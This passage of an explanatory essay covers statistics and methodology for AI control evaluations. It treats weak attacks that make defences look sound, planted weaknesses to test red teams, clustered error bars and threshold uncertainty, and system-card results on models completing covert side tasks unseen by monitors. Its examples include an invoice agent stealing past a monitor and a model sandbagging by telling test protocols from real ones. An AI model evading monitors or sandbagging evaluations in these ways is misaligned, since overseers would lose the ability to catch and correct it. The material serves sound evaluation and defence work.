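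A different threshold might change the comparison. In another test, Mayoral-Vilches applied the same fast score to 165 attacks and 70 harmless examples, and its ranking separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. But it flagged only 21 attacks at the threshold of 0.5, compared with 88 at 0.2, and it flagged no harmless examples at either threshold. A threshold of 0.5 was therefore much too high in that test, though it may well have been too low on AgentDojo, given how much honest work the guard blocked. Evaluators can't check this by applying new thresholds to the old AgentDojo scores, as they could with the invoice monitor. The guard intervenes while the agent is working and changes what the agent does next, so each new point on the curve requires a new set of runs.

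## Testing whether an attack was strong enough: the case of adversarial examples

The guard that looked for fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks on alias3-micro, probably because the attacks were weak. Researchers who study adversarial examples have struggled for years to tell whether a defense is strong or the attacks on it were weak. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. The change may be too small for a person to notice.

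Researchers who propose a defence usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one within a fixed limit. Like measured safety in a control evaluation, this number can be high because the defence works or because the attacker failed to find alterations that would have fooled the classifier.

### How weak attacks made defences look sound

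*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains why testing a classifier with a particular attack can underestimate its true error rate, which is how often it errs when an attacker finds the worst permitted alteration of every image. Researchers usually can't compute that rate, so they run one attack and record how often it succeeds. Every success is a real error, but the attack may miss other alterations that would have worked. Sampling error aside, the recorded error rate is therefore at or below the true one.

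The same holds for a control evaluation. If u(a) is the true uncaught success rate of attack policy a, then

safety against policy a = 1 − u(a) ≥ 1 − (the highest u of any policy available to the agent)

Running policy a more times doesn't close the gap between the two sides. Uesato and colleagues call the equivalent gap for classifiers "obscurity", because the defence hides its weaknesses from one attack without removing them.

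They measured how large the gap can be by testing published defences again with stronger attacks:

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them | 75% | about 10% |
| A denoiser that won a defence competition | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding of images | 36% | about 1% |
| Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples | 47% | no lower |

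The earlier figures come from the researchers' own replications and differ somewhat from the published ones. The rows also use two different image sets, so they don't show which defence is best.

The denoiser had done well against more than 100 attacks in the competition, but none of the attackers knew which defence they faced, and the number of attacks evidently didn't make up for this. Adversarial training held up, so a good result for a defence doesn't always mean the attack was weak.

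Uesato and colleagues also tested a detector, which is closer to a control monitor. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 99.7% of adversarial examples from an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but none from an attack that was.

A second study from the same year suggests that these cases were typical. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make common attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. They reduced the accuracy of one defence, random resizing and padding, from 32.8% to zero. Its inventors had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

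Both studies tested PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks to reduce its accuracy under attack from 75%, in their own version, to about 10%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it from the published claim of 46% to about 9%. It's somewhat reassuring that separate teams got such similar results, although a third team could still find a better attack.

The problem has since reappeared with language models. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none withstood strong attacks adapted to its design. In one comparison, a fixed set of attacks failed in every scenario, though human attackers succeeded in all of them.

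### Warning signs of a weak attack

One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but the defender has to show that no attack would succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about hiring experts to break into a company's systems. If they get in easily, the defences are weak, but a real attacker might succeed even if the experts fail.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) tells evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary and to try as hard as they can to break their own defence. Random testing is no substitute for this effort. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary who searches for it may find it.

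They also recommend some checks that can expose a weak attack without a better one to compare it with. Most of them rely on the fact that giving an attacker more freedom should never make the attack less successful:

- An attacker who knows how the defence works should do at least as well as one who doesn't.
- A looser limit on alterations should raise the success rate, and with no limit at all the attack should always succeed.
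- Doubling the attacker's search effort should make little difference. If it helps a lot, the evaluators stopped too early.

The published results for one of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined fail the first check. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the defended classifier. But when they reused adversarial examples made for a different classifier, accuracy fell to 67%. An attacker with full access could have used the same examples, so the 80% figure had to be too high. Athalye and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 30%.

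Control evaluators can use the same checks. If the invoice agent steals less successfully after the red team tells it how the monitor works, something is probably wrong with the attack policy. Evaluators can also remove the monitor to see how often the agent fails for reasons other than being caught.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence may satisfy their whole checklist and still be completely ineffective. They also note that a published accuracy figure goes out of date once someone finds a better attack. If a later attack cuts a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, anyone comparing defences should use the 80% figure.

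### Planting a weakness to test the attack

A more direct check is whether the attack can find a weakness that the evaluators know is there. Carlini and colleagues briefly suggested trying new attacks on deliberately insecure models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into what they call an active test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They change the defence just enough to guarantee that every test image has an adversarial example, then run the original attack again. If the attack fails against the modified defence, its failure against the original is poor evidence that the original works.

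The early layers of an image classifier turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer uses them to choose a label. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the early layers, which contain most of the defence, and train a new last layer for each test image. In most of their tests, they create 999 random alterations of the image well within the permitted limit and one at the limit. They train the new layer to give one label to the original image and the 999, and another label to the one at the limit. If the layer learns this perfectly, the altered image at the limit is an adversarial example by construction. Otherwise, they skip that test image.

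The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed.

Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two, which nobody had done before. For one defence, the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test. They traced the low score to a bug in the evaluation code, fixed it, and gave the attack more steps. The attack then scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack that also tried to evade the detector scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

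The test caught 11 of the 13 original evaluations, all of which turned out to be flawed, so it detected about 85% of flawed evaluations. This doesn't show how often it would fail a sound evaluation. The improved attacks provide some evidence on this, because they broke all 13 defences, yet four of them still failed the test. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an attack is useless, and an attack that has already defeated the defence doesn't need to pass. In those four cases, the low score probably means that an even stronger attack exists.

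Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to change whatever label the classifier gave, so it sometimes corrected labels that were already wrong. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because the modified classifier never starts out wrong. In the other, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and purely random alterations succeeded on more than 75% of images.

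The test always includes a random attack as a baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack being tested almost always succeeds. If the random attack does nearly as well at that point, passing means little. A harder version can also separate good attacks from mediocre ones. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced the same defence's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they made the planted weakness harder to find, the first two attacks succeeded less and less often, while the third and strongest still succeeded every time.

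Detectors need a second test because a detector may rarely flag anything on the modified task, in which case an attack that doesn't account for it would pass. The second test requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector does flag. Only an attack that accounts for the detector should pass both tests. The attack in the example above, which didn't, scored 0.26 and 0.63.

### A planted weakness in a control evaluation

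Suppose the invoice company has improved its protocol, and the red team achieved only two uncaught thefts in 200 runs. The evaluators make a copy of the protocol with a monitor that ignores refunds, one of five kinds of payment the agent can make. They first check with a scripted run that the agent can steal through a refund without the monitor flagging it. The red team then attacks the copy with the same model, budget and access to the monitor as before, but nobody tells it that the monitor ignores refunds.

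The red team should repeat its whole search for an attack policy, because a policy written for the original monitor may never try a refund. That policy's failure would then be weak evidence about the red team's ability. Attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem because they search again for each classifier.

Passing shouldn't require 95% here. If the agent succeeds in 70% of runs without a monitor, and refunds are no harder than other thefts, the evaluators can expect at most about 70%. An agent that chose the kind of payment at random would pick refunds a fifth of the time. If the monitor catches everything else, that agent would succeed uncaught in about 0.2 × 70% = 14% of runs.

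| Uncaught thefts from the copy | What the evaluators could conclude |
|---|---|
| 6 of 200 (3%) | The red team missed a weakness that random choice would have found, so the original 99% safety is poor evidence |
| 30 of 200 (15%) | The red team did about as well as random choice |
| 130 of 200 (65%) | The red team can find and use a weakness of this kind |

With the last result, the evaluators could be fairly confident that the original monitor has no blind spot of the same kind that is equally easy to find. It might still have one that is harder to find or of a different kind, such as failing to connect two payments that look innocent separately. Zimmermann and colleagues call their test a necessary condition for a good evaluation, but don't claim it is sufficient. Planting several weaknesses, from obvious to obscure, would probably be more informative than planting one.

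If the attacker is the same model that the company plans to deploy, evaluators must also consider sandbagging. A hostile model could pass the test by exploiting the planted weakness but hold back on a real weakness. To do this, it would need to tell the two protocols apart, so the copy with the planted weakness should resemble the original as closely as possible.

Some defences can't be attacked properly within a study's budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, didn't have the budget to test one defence against an attacker who adapts to it, and reports this next to the results. That seems better than publishing a score from a weak attack without comment.

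### Choosing the best policy for each task

A red team that has several attack policies usually reports the one with the highest average success rate. This can hide how vulnerable the protocol is. Take two new invented policies and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Uncaught success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Uncaught success | Failure | 50% |
| Policy B | Failure | Uncaught success | 50% |
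| Best policy for each task | Uncaught success | Uncaught success | 100% |

The best single policy succeeds on half of the tasks, yet the protocol is vulnerable on both. The two calculations differ only in the order of their steps:

best single policy = highest, over policies, of the average over tasks
best policy per task = average, over tasks, of the highest over policies

The second number can never be lower than the first. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend reporting the second number for attacks on classifiers, where each image takes the place of a task. Carlini et al. add that the two numbers are often very close in practice. In the study by Uesato et al., a second attack on adversarial training added only 0.2% of images to those on which the first had succeeded, so choosing the best attack for each image would have lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. A large difference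 between the two numbers means that the policies exploit different weaknesses and a policy combining them might be much stronger than either.

A real attacker would reach 100% only by always picking the right policy before seeing the results. This matters less for image classifiers, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier can try every attack in private and use whichever works. An agent inside a company may get only one chance at each batch of invoices, and may be taken out of use if it is caught. If it picks the right policy 80% of the time, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if it can't tell the two tasks apart, it can do no better than 50%.

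The usual reply is that 100% is a cautious bound, because no way of choosing among the tested policies can beat it. If a protocol is safe enough by this measure, the company doesn't need to work out how well the agent would choose. But the bound is cautious only about that choice, and an untested policy could still do better on some task.

If the bound is too high to be reassuring, evaluators can get a more realistic estimate by writing a rule that chooses between policies using only what the agent can see beforehand. For example, the rule might use policy A when a supplier has changed its bank details and policy B otherwise. Evaluators would choose the rule using some of the tasks and measure its success rate on the rest.

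The bound is also misleading if success is partly random and the evaluators run each policy only once per task. Suppose two policies each succeed 30% of the time on every task, independently. At least one of them will succeed on 1 − 0.7² = 51% of tasks, even though no choice between them could beat 30%. Giving one policy repeated attempts inflates the success rate in the same way. To avoid this, evaluators need to run each policy several times on each task and compare estimated success rates instead of single outcomes.

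### Testing every attack against every monitor

Zimmermann and colleagues write that the strength of an attack "is not an absolute value" but depends on the defence. Suppose that a red team tests policies A and B against two monitors, both with a false positive rate of 1%, and gets these uncaught success rates:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
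| Policy B | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Average | 25% | 17.5% | 21.25% |

Policy A is the stronger attack against monitor 1, but policy B is the stronger attack against monitor 2, so no single strength score for each policy could rank them correctly against both monitors.

Suppose the company had tested monitor 1 with policy A last year and monitor 2 with policy B this year. It would see the uncaught success rate fall from 30% to 25%, and might credit the new monitor with a 5-point gain. The full table shows that the new monitor lowers the rate by 20 points against policy A but raises it by 5 points against policy B. The company couldn't work out either figure from the two tests it ran, but it could get both by also running the old attack on the new monitor and the new attack on the old one.

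Averages help only if the effects of the attack and the monitor roughly add up. Policy B is 2.5 points stronger than policy A on average, and monitor 2 lets through 7.5 points less than monitor 1. If only those two differences mattered, policy A would succeed 23.75% of the time against monitor 1 and 16.25% against monitor 2. The actual rates are 6.25 points higher against monitor 1 and 6.25 points lower against monitor 2. This remainder is called an interaction. It is larger than the effect of either the attack or the monitor alone, which shift the success rate from the overall average by 1.25 and 3.75 points. If policy A had instead scored 30% and 20%, and policy B 20% and 10%, there would be no interaction, and it would be fair to call A 10 points stronger against these two monitors.

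The ranking of monitors can also depend on which attack policy is used to test them. Monitor 1 is safer when both are tested only against policy B (80% to 75%), but monitor 2 is safer when each is tested against the policy that is stronger against it (75% to 70%). *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) describes a real example from a benchmark in which AI systems defend a simulated computer network. The same defender scored about −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and −843 against another, where a score closer to zero is better. Three published rankings of defenders used only the standard attacker, and the study warns that a ranking against one attacker is not evidence of how the defenders would rank against another.

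*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same set of image classifiers and capped how many times each attack could query the classifier. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and some contained programming errors, so an attack's name doesn't reliably indicate its strength.

For each classifier, they combine the best result that any attack achieved on each image, much like the best policy per task. They then plot accuracy against the size of the permitted alteration. A strong attack makes the curve drop quickly, leaving less area under it. An attack's score on that classifier, which they call local optimality, is

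local optimality = area that the attack removes / area that the combined best attack removes

A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) averages each attack's scores over all classifiers and ranks attacks by this average, which it calls global optimality. The paper describes the combined attack as an "empirical best solution". It is only as strong as the attacks in the collection, so one of them could score 1 even if all of them were weak.

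A control evaluator could divide each policy's uncaught success rate by the best policy's rate against the same monitor. Suppose the best rate is 40% against monitor 1 and 30% against monitor 2. Policy A then scores 0.75 and 0.33, for an average of 0.54, and policy B scores 0.50 and 0.83, for an average of 0.67. Policy B leads only because of which monitors the evaluator included. If the evaluator added two more monitors on which the policies scored the same as on monitor 1, policy A would lead 0.65 to 0.58. A company that uses monitor 1 should ignore both averages and look at the results for that monitor.

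## Sampling error: the case of language-model benchmarks

Even if the attack policy and the monitor stay the same, another 200 attack runs would probably give a somewhat different uncaught success rate. Language-model benchmarks have the same problem, because a model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark contains. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of the model's average over that population, and standard formulas give its likely error.

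Miller's basic tool is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For n independent runs that each succeed or fail, with a measured success rate of p,

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. In the invoice example, 56 of 200 attack runs were uncaught successes, so p is 0.28, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points and the interval is about 22% to 34%. Safety against this one attack policy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 78%.

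### When several runs share a task

That interval assumes that the 200 runs are independent. Benchmark questions often aren't. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

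clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − p)(sⱼ − p))

Here SE is the simple standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same passage, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores on the same passage tend to be high or low together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, Miller got a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, compared to 0.44 with the simple formula. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the correction made little difference (0.51 compared to 0.46).

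Suppose the invoice company's 200 attack runs were really 10 repeats of 20 tasks, where each task is one batch of invoices. When all the groups are the same size, the correction amounts to multiplying the squared standard error by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, every task is equally easy to attack. If ρ is 1, the attack either always works or never works on a given task. With ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error rises to about 6.1 points, and the interval widens to about 16% to 40%. The 200 runs contain only as much information about the true rate as 54 independent ones.

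An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller also reports results for MGSM, which has 250 groups of translated maths questions, averaging ten per group. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points and the simple one was 0.86, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28.

Repeating the same 20 tasks 100 times each would only narrow the interval to about 17% to 39%, because the estimate would still depend on which 20 tasks the evaluators happened to choose. Running 200 different tasks once each would narrow it to 22% to 34% with a tenth of the runs. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the attacking model's temperature, because this changes the behaviour under study. An agent that gets away with theft in 30% of runs on every task might never do so at a temperature of zero.

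This assumes that the company cares about batches beyond the 20 it tested. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the agent would only ever see those 20 batches, the differences between them would not be a source of error, and the interval would be about 23% to 33%. But the company presumably wants to know how the agent will do on next month's invoices, so it needs the wide interval.

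### Few successes, or none

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on small benchmarks. With 100 simulated questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals also did badly with little data, so the 16% to 40% interval above is probably a bit too narrow.

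The simple formula is worst when successes are rare. Suppose again that the company improves its protocol and the red team gets only two uncaught successes in 200 independent runs. The simple interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, even though a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. The Wilson interval here is 0.3% to 3.6%, so a protocol with a measured safety of 99% might really have a safety of about 96%. For the original 56 successes in 200 runs, the Wilson interval is almost the same as the simple one.

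If an attack fails in all 200 runs, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved that the attack never works. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate u that is still reasonably consistent with 200 failures. The chance of no successes in 200 independent runs is (1 − u)^200, which falls to 5% when u is about 1.5%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. For n runs without a success, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs.

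A rate of 1.5% may be too high. At that rate, an agent that handled 10,000 batches a month and followed this attack policy on all of them would get away with about 150 thefts a month. The upper limit is also much higher if the runs share tasks. In the extreme case where every repeat of a task has the same outcome, 200 runs on 20 tasks amount to 20 observations, and the limit is about 14%. Evaluators can't estimate the intraclass correlation when every run fails, so a red team that expects very few successes should use as many different tasks as it can.

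### The threshold is also an estimate

The invoice monitor's threshold of 62 came from one set of 1,000 honest runs, and another set might have put it at 58 or 67. Even if the honest runs are independent, ten flags in 1,000 are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 honest batches a month, the staff could face about 50 to 180 false alarms, but they only have time for about 100.

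Whether this makes the safety figure less certain depends on what the company wants to estimate. If it will keep the threshold at 62, it needs the uncaught success rate at 62, and only the false positive rate is in doubt. But if it wants to compare two monitors at a false positive rate of 1%, it has to allow for the chance that 62 is the wrong threshold.

This error can be as large as the error from the attack runs. In the earlier safety-usefulness table, the uncaught success rate was 35% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 28% at 1% and 12% at 5%. Suppose those are the true rates, and interpolate linearly between them. If a threshold meant to give a 1% false positive rate actually gives between 0.5% and 1.8%, the uncaught success rate will be between 35% and 25%. This range would narrow with additional honest runs but not with additional attack runs.

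Evaluators can account for both sources of error with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the evaluation by drawing new samples from the data they already have. Suppose the honest runs are 50 repeats of the same 20 tasks. The evaluators would then

1. draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some come up several times and others not at all;
2. take all the honest runs and all the attack runs for each task drawn, counting them twice if the task came up twice;
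3. set a new threshold that flags 1% of these honest runs;
4. calculate the uncaught success rate at that threshold.

They would repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Keeping the threshold at 62 throughout would ignore the error in the threshold. Drawing individual runs instead of whole tasks would treat repeated runs of the same task as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason. The honest and attack runs for a task also need to stay together, because the task affects the scores of both.

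Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but makes an exception for complicated estimators, which seem to include a rate that depends on a refitted threshold. However, the bootstrap is unreliable with only 20 tasks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere. The 1% threshold makes this worse because it depends on a handful of honest runs. If most of the highest honest scores come from one of the 20 tasks, about 36% of the bootstrap samples will omit that task, and the threshold will drop sharply in those samples. With so few tasks, the bootstrap is probably best for showing that the simple interval is too narrow, and the solution is to test more tasks.

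None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge, which more runs do not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones.

### Comparing two attack policies

Miller illustrates comparisons with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

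| Benchmark | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only clear result, because only the MATH interval excludes zero. Dreadnought leads on the other two benchmarks by slightly larger margins, but HumanEval, for example, has only 164 questions, compared with 5,000 for MATH.

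The intervals in the table use paired differences. Both models answered the same questions, so Miller subtracts one score from the other on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the two models tend to find the same questions hard, much of the variation cancels out. With r as the correlation between the two sets of scores,

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

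On MATH, r is 0.5, and pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from about 1.0 points to 0.7.

A red team can do the same with attack policies. Suppose it tests two policies with 10 runs on each of 20 tasks and gets uncaught success rates of 35% and 20%. With the same design effect as before, the standard errors are about 6.5 and 5.4 points. If each policy had its own 20 tasks, the interval for the 15-point difference would be about −2 to 32 points, so the policies might be equally strong. If both used the same tasks and r is 0.5, the interval is about 3 to 27 points, and the red team can be fairly confident that the first policy is stronger without doing more runs.

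Repeats also help more in a paired comparison than in measuring a single policy. In Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to tell them apart. Either pairing or averaging over many answers to each question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, and most of what remains is randomness in the answers, which averaging reduces.

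The models in Wang's data mostly tend to get the same questions wrong, but attack policies may be less alike. If one policy works mainly on tasks where the other fails, r is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. Evaluators should still use the paired standard error, because the unpaired one would be too small.

Even with pairing, the difference in the 20-task invoice example has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true gap would have to be about 17 points for the red team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes about 969 questions under fairly favourable assumptions. Few control evaluations could run that many tasks, so small differences between attack policies or between protocols will often be impossible to confirm.

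### Choosing the best of many policies

Comparing more than two policies makes it more likely that at least one difference will look real by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair seemed to differ. The Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each pair, cut this to about 4%. In real data on six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three did afterwards.

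The correction deals with false differences, but the winner's score is still too high on average. Suppose a red team tries ten attack policies that all have a true uncaught success rate of 28%, with 200 independent runs for each. The best will score about 33% on average, or about 35% if the team tries 50 policies. Trying many policies is good practice because red teams are supposed to look for the strongest attack, but the winner's score on the runs used to choose it reflects both its strength and chance.

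Overestimating an attack makes the protocol look less safe than it is, which distorts comparisons. A protocol tested against 50 such policies would look about 5 points less safe than an equally good one tested against two. The same bias is more dangerous when the company chooses between protocols. If it tests ten versions of its monitor that all actually let through 28% of attacks and keeps the one with the best result, that version will seem to let through only about 23%.

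The remedy is to hold out some tasks. The red team develops and compares its policies on one set of tasks, chooses a winner, and runs that policy unchanged on tasks it has not used. The evaluators report only the second result. The winner's earlier luck doesn't carry over, so a policy with a true rate of 28% will score 28% on average. The evaluators need to split the data by task, because otherwise a policy could exploit a quirk of one batch during development and get credit for it again in the test. If the red team sees the held-out result and then improves the policy, it needs new tasks for the next test.

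According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's programme tests models on datasets that their developers can't access, so that the test questions don't end up in the training data. A control evaluation would similarly have to hide its held-out tasks from both the red team and the people who tune the monitor.

When there are few tasks to begin with, holding some out leaves too few for a precise final score. If the invoice company kept ten of its 20 tasks for the final test, the interval around a 28% result would be about 11% to 45%. It would do better to write new tasks for the final test than to split the ones it has. Held-out tasks also remove only the part of a red team's advantage that comes from luck. A red team that tries 50 policies may well find a stronger attack than one that tries two, and that advantage should remain in the held-out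 score.

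## Comparing protocols, models and studies: the case of developers' system cards

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model, and readers naturally compare each card with the previous one. A higher uncaught success rate in the new card may only mean that the red team searched harder, or that the monitor, the tasks or the definition of success changed.

Anthropic published three such cards in the summer of 2026, for Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September). Each reports how often the new model and several older ones completed a covert side task without a monitor catching them. In the July card, Anthropic explains that if a model did too well on these tests, the company could no longer trust its evidence about the model's behaviour or be confident in its monitoring.

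### What Anthropic reports about the tests

All three cards use SHADE-Arena, the benchmark of paired main and side tasks mentioned earlier. These are the conditions for each set of results:

| SHADE-Arena | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.6 in one set of experiments, otherwise not stated | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's current instructions for internal monitoring |
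| What the monitor sees | The agent's reasoning, except in one setting | The agent's reasoning, except in one setting | The agent's reasoning, except in one setting |
| Threshold | Value not stated | Value not stated | Value not stated |
| Denominator | Averaged by task, with errors excluded in one set of experiments and their treatment otherwise not stated | Runs without errors, averaged by task | Runs without errors, averaged by task |
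| Agent's reasoning budget | Differs between models in one setting | Extended thinking, amount not stated | None, low and maximum |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Varies, not stated | Varies, not stated |
| 95% intervals | Resampling tasks | Resampling runs | Resampling runs |

("Extended thinking" is a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it acts.)

The second test gives the agent a real Linux machine and a job in software engineering or system administration. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed it with the company EquiStamp. The test appears as LinuxArena in the July and September cards, and the June card uses what seems to be an earlier version, LinuxBench.

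| LinuxBench or LinuxArena | June | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A subset, size not stated | A subset, size not stated | A subset, size not stated |
| Monitor | Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8, with the same instructions as above |
| What the monitor sees | Unclear | Everything, including the agent's reasoning | Everything, including the agent's reasoning |
| Threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
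| Denominator | Not stated | Not stated | Runs without errors, averaged by task |
| Agent's reasoning budget | Extended thinking | Extended thinking | With and without extended thinking |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 95% intervals | Method not stated | Resampling, unit not stated | Resampling runs |

One entry is "unclear" because Anthropic describes the difference between the two June settings in two ways. In the text, the difference is whether the monitor reasons before giving its score, but in the caption it is whether the monitor sees the agent's reasoning.

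In September, Mythos 5.1 completed covert side tasks undetected about as often as the best earlier Claude models on one test and more often on a second, though most of its attempts failed.

### Which changes break the comparison

Comparisons within a card are usually reasonable because each card includes results for older models under its own conditions. Comparisons between cards are much less reliable. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported an 18% success rate on SHADE-Arena with extended thinking. In June, Anthropic reported a near-zero rate for the same model on the same benchmark, again with extended thinking. Presumably something about the test had changed, rather than the model. Comparing February's 18% with June's near-zero figure for Mythos 5 would make the newer model seem far less capable of evading the monitor, although the two models scored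 about the same in June.

Two changes can also push the rate in opposite directions. Between June and September, Anthropic switched to a newer monitor, which should make attacks harder, and added an automated search for better instructions to the attacking model, which should make them more successful. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the rate for an older model, Mythos Preview, rose from 15.5% in June to slightly more than 25% in September. This increase doesn't show that the new monitor is worse. Anthropic would have to test both monitors with the same attack instructions to find out.

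The threshold makes a change of monitor even harder to interpret, because the same score can mean different things on different monitors. Anthropic doesn't report a false positive rate with these results, so readers can't tell whether the new monitor catches more attacks because it better distinguishes them from harmless behavior or because it flags more of both.

Differences in reasoning budget can distort comparisons even within a card. In June, when the monitor couldn't see the agents' reasoning, Anthropic ran the two Mythos models at maximum effort and the other models without extended thinking, so the gap between the two groups reflects both the models and their budgets. Labels can also be wrong. Gray Swan, which runs prompt injection tests for Anthropic, discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking because the default setting had changed.

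The definition of success has changed too. When Anthropic introduced SHADE-Arena in 2025, a model succeeded only if it completed both the main task and the side task and evaded the monitor. In the 2026 cards, it only has to complete the side task undetected, so the same runs would score at least as high under the newer definition.

Changing the intervals doesn't change the success rate, but it does change how certain that rate looks. In both June and July, Anthropic noted that successes were concentrated in a few tasks. As with the invoice company's 20 tasks, resampling runs leaves out the error from the choice of tasks. A newer card with narrower intervals may therefore be no more precise about how the model would do on other tasks.

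### How much effort goes into the attack

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by improving its instructions. Without enough elicitation, a test can make a capable model look harmless. In June, Mythos 5 scored near zero on SHADE-Arena with the standard instructions when the monitor could see its reasoning. After an automated search for better instructions, it scored 9.2%. Anthropic also tried further training, which helped less. It concluded that the near-zero result underestimated the model.

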